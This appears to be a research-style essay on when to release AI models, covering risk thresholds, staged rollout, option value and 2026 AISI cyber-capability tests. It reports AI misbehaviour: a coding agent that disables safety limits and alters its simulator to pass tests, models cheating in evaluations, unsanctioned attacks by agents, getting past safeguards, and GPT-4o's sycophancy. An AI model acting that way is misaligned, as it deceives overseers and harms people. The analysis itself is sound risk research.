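Two advisers can also reject a weaker version of the model for opposite reasons, even though both would agree that it is slightly safer. One thinks both versions are far past the threshold, so weakening the model achieves little, while the other thinks both are far below it, so weakening the model is unnecessary.

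These calculations depend on having a probability for each position. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Economic dynamics*, a textbook chapter that discusses environmental tipping points, says decisions are much harder when we have no idea of the probability than when we do, as with a coin toss or a weather forecast. A commenter on Pannell Discussions' *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), who used the same kind of cumulative probability curve in a paper, warned that even with such a curve the problem is not a one-shot choice. A developer that releases the weaker model may learn something about the threshold before it decides on the stronger one. Risk also does not have to come in a single jump, and evidence is needed to determine how sharply measured capabilities rise.

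A middle level of capability can be best even without a threshold. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI whose goal only roughly matches what its designer wants. In one of their examples, a power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. An agent too weak to get its code accepted would have had no effect, good or bad.

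Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer gives it an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some combination of a goal and a limit on how hard the agent pursues it gives a better result than the harmless but useless baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a combination or whether a developer's actual goal would work. The limit applies to the agent itself, so the theorem doesn't support giving an unrestricted agent to fewer customers.

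### Limited use when the risk is known

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) cites work by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which limited deployment can be best even when a technology's dangers are already known. That description is correct, but convex risk alone doesn't explain either result.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% each year it is used and carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. A planner chooses how many years to use it. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less to them. The planner should stop using AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

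At an annual risk of 1%, use should continue until the ratio rises from today's 6 to 10. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years. People are then 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction by that point is 33%. On the model's scale, expected wellbeing is 6 with no use of AI, about 6.7 with 40 years of use, and about 5.9 with 100 years, so the middle option is better than either extreme. At an annual risk of 2%, the target ratio is 5, which is already below today's, so the best choice is not to use AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

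In this model, total risk grows slightly more slowly than the years of use, since extinction can happen only once. Limited use is still best, because each further gain in consumption is worth less than the last. If wellbeing levels off faster than the logarithm of consumption, the planner should stop much sooner. In one such case with a 1% annual risk, the best choice is 4.5 years of use, which carries a 4% chance of extinction.

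Jones also considers a risk that comes all at once, when society adopts the technology. This harm is indivisible, so the best choice is to adopt only if the risk is below a cutoff. With the measure of wellbeing that levels off faster, the cutoff is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, because extra years of life don't lose value in the way extra consumption does. The added health benefit raises the acceptable risk, but it doesn't justify partial adoption.

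In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume that risk is convex. Their planner chooses a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or spending on protection. The hazard rate is proportional to x^β, with β greater than 1, so the first sacrifices reduce risk the most. They consider this assumption reasonable and offer an estimate to support it, but they don't prove it.

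Even so, full use is best at first. While society is relatively poor, extra consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up. The planner starts to hold back only after a certain date, and holds back more as people grow richer. In a simulation with β = 2, the same curve as x² in the running example, that date comes about 100 years after 1949. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the simulation's numbers to make the pattern clear, so the date isn't a forecast. Their result matches A's position in the running example that harm can be convex while the danger is still too small to justify any limit.

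Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it is unappealing for the planner to make no sacrifice until that date. If the first safety measures are extremely effective, some limit is worthwhile from the start. Their estimate of β gives some support to this. It uses Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's earlier judgement that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut existential risk from 1.85% to at most 1.75%. That spending is less than a thousandth of the world's consumption over the period, and it would remove at least 5% of the risk. From this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that β is above 86, but they caution that the figure doesn't show the formula holds at other levels of sacrifice.

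Applying a figure for the whole world to one model would be a leap, but a curve that steep shows how close to full release a "middle" option can be. With β = 87 and A's 2%, the best exposure is about 0.97. Turning away the last 3% of users removes about 94% of the risk and raises the value of the release from +80 to +96. Serving only half the users instead would give up nearly half the benefit to remove the last few per cent of the risk.

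### Slower progress and cumulative risk

A developer might also reach the same final level of release more slowly. Whether this reduces the total danger depends on the shape of another curve, which relates risk to speed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a dangerous technology in the world, and it builds up for as long as society remains at that stage. Transition risk comes from introducing new technology. In their model, annual transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Halving the speed doubles the time needed to make the same progress, so total transition risk is multiplied by 2^(1−ζ).

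| Value of ζ | Annual risk at half speed | Total risk over the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | Unchanged | Doubles |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Rises by 41% |
| 1 | Halves | Unchanged |
| 2 | Falls by three quarters | Halves |

If safety policy is held fixed, slower progress lowers cumulative risk only when annual risk is convex in the speed of progress (ζ > 1). When ζ = 1, each new technology carries its own risk however quickly the next one follows, so slowing down only postpones the danger. The same reasoning applies to a staged release that will eventually reach everyone. A slower rollout could prevent many attacks if defenders can repair 100 security flaws a month and attackers using the model find 300, but it doesn't reduce the total risk if each new user brings a fixed chance of disaster on joining.

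In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the condition is harder to meet when policy responds, because faster progress prompts the planner to spend more on safety. Once the planner is limiting use, a brief slowdown reduces risk only if ζ is above 3, assuming β = 2 and that extra consumption loses value at a typical rate. They warn that the formula overstates the effect of the policy response, because it treats every safety measure as protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does that, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

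Unlike slowing down, stopping altogether before developing a dangerous technology means a society never faces the transition risk. But if its existing technology poses a constant state risk, stopping forever makes a catastrophe eventually certain. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

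2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post about the paper, draws a broader lesson for executives, that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions and that risk "is outrun". Without a policy response, the condition is that ζ is greater than 1, which isn't obviously narrow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a speed-up of all technology together, in the same order. They say that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, and that delaying a particular one while protective tools advance may well reduce risk. A developer deciding about one model is much closer to delaying a particular technology than to slowing all of them.

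Gan makes a similar distinction for AI development. In Gan's analysis, the risk of training a stronger model depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed, while the risk of operating models grows with every month they are in use. Slowing down leaves the training risk unchanged and adds to the operating risk, unless the developer uses the extra time to make its models safer.

In Gan's plan, a company uses that time to put all its computing power into safety research first, and then follows its original course of development. Computing power quadruples every year in Gan's model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and much of the rest can go to further safety work. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the delayed plan reduces the probability that people irreversibly lose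 control of AI from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 8% assumes that safety research is productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on both monthly risk and delay, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

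## Evidence on how sharply risk rises with capability

The threshold model assumes that risk jumps at some level of capability. Nobody can observe that jump before a release, because the harm has not happened yet, so developers and governments test what a model can do instead. But test scores and harm can each jump without the other jumping.

### The Zero Energy test

One of the sharpest jumps on record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and chose not to plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models that tried to take control of the research systems without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in June, failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2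 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released about three months after Sol, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an intruder, and some standard protections were off. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The results are therefore weaker evidence of whether the models could break into a network than of what they can do once inside.

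But real networks are often less secure than this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, though, the NCSC also cautions that the test doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

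Irregular, a company that tests AI models, compared Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tasks and found much smaller differences.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% | Irregular |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% | Irregular |

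The gap between Sol and Astra ranges from 1 to 100 percentage points, depending on the test. Sol already did so well on simulated network attacks that there was little room for improvement, while Zero Energy happened to be too hard for Sol but not for Astra. The two models scored about the same on evasion, which matters because Zero Energy had no staff to evade. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

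### Why pass-or-fail tests look abrupt

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and a model has the same chance of completing each one, independently of the others, and stops at its first failure. Its chance of finishing the attack is the chance of completing one step, raised to the power of 32.

| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of finishing the attack |
|---|---|---|
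| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A model whose success rate on each step improves from 90% to 98% goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it half the time. Someone who sees only the last column might conclude that the model has gained a new ability.

Results were similar on The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI network with 32 steps that takes human professionals about 20 hours. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten attempts, raising the best success rate from 0% to 30%. The average number of steps completed rose less sharply, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack,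 solves 73% of CTFs*.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities it examined in one large collection of tasks appeared under two measures, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. When arithmetic was scored by how close each answer was to the correct one, models improved smoothly with size.

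Later work suggests that scoring methods don't explain every sudden jump in capability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction had improved past a certain point, even under smooth measures. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing a model can use during a test changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier models seem to be improving.

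A jump in measured capability that comes from pass-or-fail scoring can still be a jump in danger, because some harms are also pass-or-fail. A model that completes 31 steps and fails at the last may have stolen nothing. Partial ability matters more when a skilled criminal can do the missing steps, so risk may rise more gradually for a model that assists experts than for one that works alone. Cheap retries also make a model dangerous at a lower level of capability. At a 3.4% success rate per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success, although each failure may alert the defenders. A typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

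### Progress across many tests

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of them measure exploitation, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Mythos Preview was a large step, but had the earlier trend continued, a model as good at exploitation would have arrived in about November 2026 instead of April.

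Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search through Project Glasswing, so companies may have found more flaws partly because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better identifies which flaws are serious.

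AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off. Even without a jump, steady doubling is fast enough to carry models past a threshold. Going from two-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks takes three doublings, or about 14 months at the February rate.

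### Biology and autonomous conduct

In biology, much of the evidence concerns how much a model helps people with little training. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, which covers a December 2025 AISI report, says that novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The size of the risk depends on the starting rate, since going from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold increases. A written procedure is only one part of making a weapon, but AISI also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory work with a model's help, which suggests that lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier. Comparing people with and without a model shows only that risk has risen. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a series of models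 to learn whether it rose steadily or suddenly.

AISI has also tracked self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Models' success rate on AISI's tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025 AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, partly because they struggled to obtain computing resources and keep access to them. A model's average score can rise a long way while one missing skill keeps the real risk low. The risk may then jump when a later model acquires that skill, even if its average score barely changes.

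The danger from a model acting on its own also depends on how often it does things nobody asked for. Philenews' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that AISI reviewed 122 evaluations from 2026 and found unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of them, most by Claude Mythos 5. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

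Nobody has shown that such misbehaviour becomes steadily more common as models improve. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI says Astra is good at respecting the limits of a task. In simulations, however, AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A stronger model that misbehaves half as often is still more dangerous if each incident does more than twice the harm.

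### From capability to harm

For a criminal to cause a catastrophe with a model, the model must be capable of the attack, and the criminal must try to use it and get past both the safeguards and the defenders. Advisers A and B could agree about the model's capability and still reach their estimates of 2% and 20%. Each probability in this invented example assumes that the events in the rows above it have happened.

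| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out the attack | 100% | 100% |
| A capable criminal group tries to use it | 50% | 50% |
| The group gets past the safeguards | 20% | 50% |
| Defenders fail to stop the attack | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 2% | 20% |

A trial of the safeguards or the defenders might bring A and B closer together, but another capability test would not. If the previous model could not carry out the attack at all, A thinks the risk from this source jumped from zero to 2%, while B thinks it jumped from zero to 20%. The capability test shows where the jump occurs, but the size of the jump depends on the other three rows.

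Limiting attackers' access to a model can delay the jump in risk until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Once they do, restricting Astra would do much less to limit the danger from hacking.

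Better safeguards can slow the rise in risk as capability grows. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards against hacking, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, the stronger model. A casual criminal might therefore get less help from Astra. A persistent one could keep trying, and if attempts were independent, eight would give about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely, which makes repeated attempts harder. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards, up from minutes for an earlier generation, though they still found a way around every system they tested.

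How sharply risk rises depends partly on how many people want to cause harm but lack the skill. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that the leading intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos mainly makes attacks cheaper. If so, it would add little to what those agencies can do. Less skilled attackers may gain much more, because Mythos needs less detailed instructions than earlier models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Risk should rise fastest when models begin to supply a skill that many would-be attackers lack, and more slowly once most of them have it.

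Defences can make risk rise more or less sharply with capability. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. If their own models help them repair flaws that quickly, a large gain in capability may bring little extra harm.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two limits that a developer can set in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a developer might rule out any release that would increase, by more than a stated number of percentage points, the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

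OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is a capability threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met this definition, and it later released Astra as its first Critical model. A and B could agree that a model had passed such a threshold and still disagree about releasing it. Under a risk threshold of 10%, the break-even level in the running example, the release would pass on A's figures and fail on B's.

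Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk. Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents and because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, developers know about the model while governments hold much of the intelligence about attackers. A company that wants to launch also has a reason to estimate low. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps, or rows in a table like the one above, so that none of them can easily steer the total.

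Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, but too unreliable to decide a release alone. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies would then have to justify where they set each capability threshold, but this would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in various industries and countries set the maximum acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

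A capability threshold can also become outdated, because the same ability may carry less risk once defences improve, or more risk if safeguards fail. Developers could allow for this by estimating how much a release adds to existing risk, but they would have to decide which other models to count when estimating that existing risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company counts the models it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

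### How precisely a developer can place its model

Before release, a developer can usually tell whether a new model is more capable than the last one, and often whether it has passed a particular capability threshold. Showing that a model has not passed one is harder. AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum, since a larger budget or human help might improve them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computing, so those tasks can't measure how much more it can do. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

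Capability can also rise between versions of the same model. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and solved another network that the earlier version had failed to solve. A developer that tests a model early and keeps training it may therefore release a more dangerous version than the one it tested. Outside testers may also get access late. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK testers until American laboratories had tested them, although the UK government says it has since secured pre-release access.

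Forecasts have not made up for the lack of evidence on how sharply risk rises with capability. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability during the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted.

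This limits how much a developer can rely on releasing a slightly weaker version. In the earlier example, doing so helped much less when the threshold's position was very uncertain. Even if a developer could locate the threshold exactly, its advisers' estimates of the harm beyond it might still differ tenfold, because capability tests provide little evidence about who will try to misuse the model or how well defenders will respond.

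## Learning from a limited release and learning by waiting

A limited release might show whether adviser A or adviser B is right about attackers, safeguards and defenders. That could make it worth running even at a small loss, much as an oil company pays for a test well before deciding whether to develop a field. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later with better information. Delay has option value too, since evidence can arrive while the developer waits.

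### The argument for staging

The argument for treating a staged release as an experiment rests on four claims:

- A small release reveals the harms that a full release would cause.
- Those harms appear while they are still small.
- The developer can reverse the release.
- The developer will act on what it sees.

OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* explains that the company meant to use findings from the smaller versions of GPT-2 in its decisions about the larger ones. But the argument works only if all four claims are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

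*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 safety measures, including staged deployment. Several thought that staging would expose problems early and give developers time to adapt their safeguards. Others objected that some harms emerge only at a larger scale or among more varied users, and that attackers can wait for the full release. Stages that miss a major risk could also create false assurance.

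The published summary doesn't give the number of experts who raised each objection. Only a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and few respondents worked in industry. But Uuk and colleagues had told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, so the objections apply even to staging done well.

### What a small release can reveal

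Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 people before releasing it to ten million. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 will reach about ten people during the limited release, so the developer has a good chance of noticing it. A harm that affects one user in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing in that group, but will reach about ten people after full release. Even if none of the 10,000 comes to harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, or 3,000 people in a full release.

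Catastrophes are even harder to learn about in this way. If harm is proportional to exposure, a stage at x = 0.1 has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe on A's estimate and a 2% chance on B's. If the two estimates were equally credible beforehand, a stage without a catastrophe lowers the probability that B is right only from 50% to 49.5%. Even a full release without a catastrophe lowers it only to 45%. To tell which estimate is right, the developer has to watch for smaller events, such as how many users try to plan attacks, how often they get past the safeguards, and how quickly defenders notice.

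Some precautions that make a limited release safe also make it less informative. Vetted partners are unlikely to use the model to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how unvetted users will behave. If harm is convex, for example growing with the square of exposure, a tenth of the exposure causes only a hundredth of the harm, which leaves the developer little to observe. Attackers also have a reason to wait for the full release, because an attack during the preview would show the developer which safeguard to repair.

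Time also limits what developers can learn from a limited release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after months of staging, testing had exposed only some of its capabilities and limitations. It also argues that closed testing cannot replace the independent scrutiny a wider release allows.

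### Unknown thresholds and delayed harm

Approaching an unknown threshold slowly doesn't reduce the risk by itself. In the earlier example, a model that scored 60 on the capability test had a 50% chance of having passed the threshold. That probability is the same whether the developer jumps from 50 to 60 or releases ten models one point apart. Smaller steps help if the developer gets a warning in time to stop, or if the harm just past the threshold is small and reversible.

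The steps also have to be small enough for the developer to see warning signs before reaching the threshold. Suppose these signs appear only in the last three points before it. A developer that moves two points at a time will always land in that range at least once, but one that moves five points at a time has about a 40% chance of skipping it.

A warning is valuable only if it can change what the developer does. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of climate tipping points, notes that a warning is unnecessary if a precaution costs nothing, since people should take it anyway. If precautions are expensive, false alarms waste money and make people less likely to trust the next warning.

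Harm can also arrive long after its cause. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the skater can still turn back until the ice breaks. In their model, the decision-maker sees the catastrophe only when it occurs, not when it is triggered, so one may already be under way without anyone knowing. They call the probability that one is under way the "legacy of the past".

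Suppose a release has an 11% chance of triggering a catastrophe. Once triggered, the catastrophe takes a year to arrive on average, with the same chance of arriving each day until it does. After a month without a catastrophe, the probability that one is on its way is still about 10%. It falls to 8.8% after three months and 4.3% after a year. A developer that widened access every two weeks would reach full release before it had learned much from the early stages.

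Liski and Salanié find that the right response to this pending risk depends on how two levels of activity compare. The first is the level at which the decision-maker would stop exploring if results arrived immediately, and the second is the level to aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come. If pulling back would greatly reduce the damage, the second level is lower than the first. When the pending risk is high, the decision-maker should then pull back sharply and expand again as time passes without a catastrophe. If pulling back would barely reduce the damage, a higher pending risk justifies more activity, because the decision-maker can at least collect the benefits until a catastrophe comes.

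Their examples are pandemics and climate change, but the distinction also matters for AI. Withdrawing a hosted model can interrupt an ongoing series of attacks, but it has no effect on weights that someone has already copied.

### Reversing a release and acting on the evidence

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* points out that withdrawing a hosted model causes little disruption while only a few selected deployers use it. But withdrawal works only if the weights stay secure. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with hosted access, planning to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

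Publishing weights lets outsiders examine and adapt the model on their own machines, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes. A developer can learn more from this than from hosted access, but cannot reverse the release.

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, shows how a small trial can mislead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model try too hard to please people, for example by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

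OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the release and acted quickly, but only after the model had been fully released. The harm was common enough to appear in the trial, but the trial mainly measured whether users liked the model, and a flattering model can do well on that measure. OpenAI has since said it will let behavioural problems block a launch even when user data look good.

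Competition can also lead a developer to continue a release after learning from one stage that its model is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy highly capable AI in which the actors most worried about extinction and about their rivals' weaker safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. A planner acting for everyone would face no such pressure and would deploy only when the expected gain to all exceeded the expected loss.

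### The example over two periods

Suppose A's 2% and B's 20% are equally likely to be right. The developer can run a stage at x = 0.1 in the first period and then choose between full release and delay in the second. The stage has a 50% chance of revealing which adviser is right. Each period has its own benefits and risk.

Without new evidence, the probability of catastrophe is 11%. Full release is worth −10, so the developer delays and gets 0. If it learned that A was right, it would release the model and gain 80, but it would still delay if it learned that B was right. Learning which one is right is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 on average, and a stage that reveals this half the time has an expected gain of 20.

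The stage also carries an expected net loss. With proportional harm, its benefit is 10 and its expected loss is 11, for a net loss of 1. With indivisible harm, the benefit is still 10 but the expected loss is 110, for a net loss of 100.

| Shape of harm | Value of the stage itself | Expected gain from learning | Total | Chance of revealing the truth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | −1 | +20 | +19 | 2.5% |
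| Saturating (h = √x) | −25 | +20 | −5 | 62% |
| Indivisible | −100 | +20 | −80 | None is high enough |

With indivisible harm, the stage is a mistake even if it is certain to reveal the truth, because learning the truth is worth only 40. If the harm can happen only once, as with a leak of the weights, the developer takes all the risk at the start of the stage, so it might as well continue to full release. That adds 100 in the second period and brings the total to 0, the same as delay. With convex harm (h = x²), the stage is worth about +9 even if the developer learns nothing.

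Real evidence is seldom conclusive. Suppose the stage always produces a verdict for A or B, and the verdict is right 80% of the time. The expected gain is then 22, slightly more than from a stage that gives a conclusive answer half the time. A verdict that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even if it favours A, the probability that B is right is still 45% and full release is worth −1.

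The advisers may not value the information from the limited stage. If B is certain of the 20%, B expects the stage to lose 10 and either confirm that estimate or reveal nothing. If A is certain of the 2%, A expects a gain of 8 from the stage and a 50% chance of a full release worth 80 afterwards. A therefore prefers the stage to delay, but sees it as a way to persuade the company. The company values the information because it doesn't know which adviser to believe.

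### When learning takes time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that adopt it will then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. The paper assumes that this learning depends only on time, so it happens at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

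Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. A sector that waits gives up some extra output but avoids the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology. As a disaster becomes less likely, society should extend the technology to sectors where one would do more damage. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, because each halving of a disaster's probability roughly doubles the damage worth risking.

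In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% probability at the start and, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these adoption rates for two versions of the new technology:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still to come | Share of sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6% a year | Share if it improves by 3.8% a year |
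|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology is slightly ahead at first because the technology soon becomes much better than the old one. After that, society should adopt it more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. With faster growth, more of the technology's value also lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it, while being stuck with a harmful technology would be very damaging.

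The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which measures how much less people value future benefits than present ones. The example uses a rate of 4% a year, barely above the faster growth rate, and adoption falls to zero as the two rates converge. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the figures for illustration, and an adoption path that takes decades offers little guidance on a model that its developer may replace within months.

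They also find that private companies tend to adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to bar it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date while allowing it in the others. A developer does something similar when it releases a model for ordinary programming but blocks hacking requests.

A developer may also learn more by waiting at some stages of development than at others. Gan asks whether a developer should pause for safety research early or wait until it has stronger models. An early pause protects more of the later development, but its lessons may become less useful as models change. In Gan's analysis, pausing later can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and the early lessons would have become less useful. Even then, the benefits may not make up for the protection the developer gave up in the meantime.

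### When learning requires use

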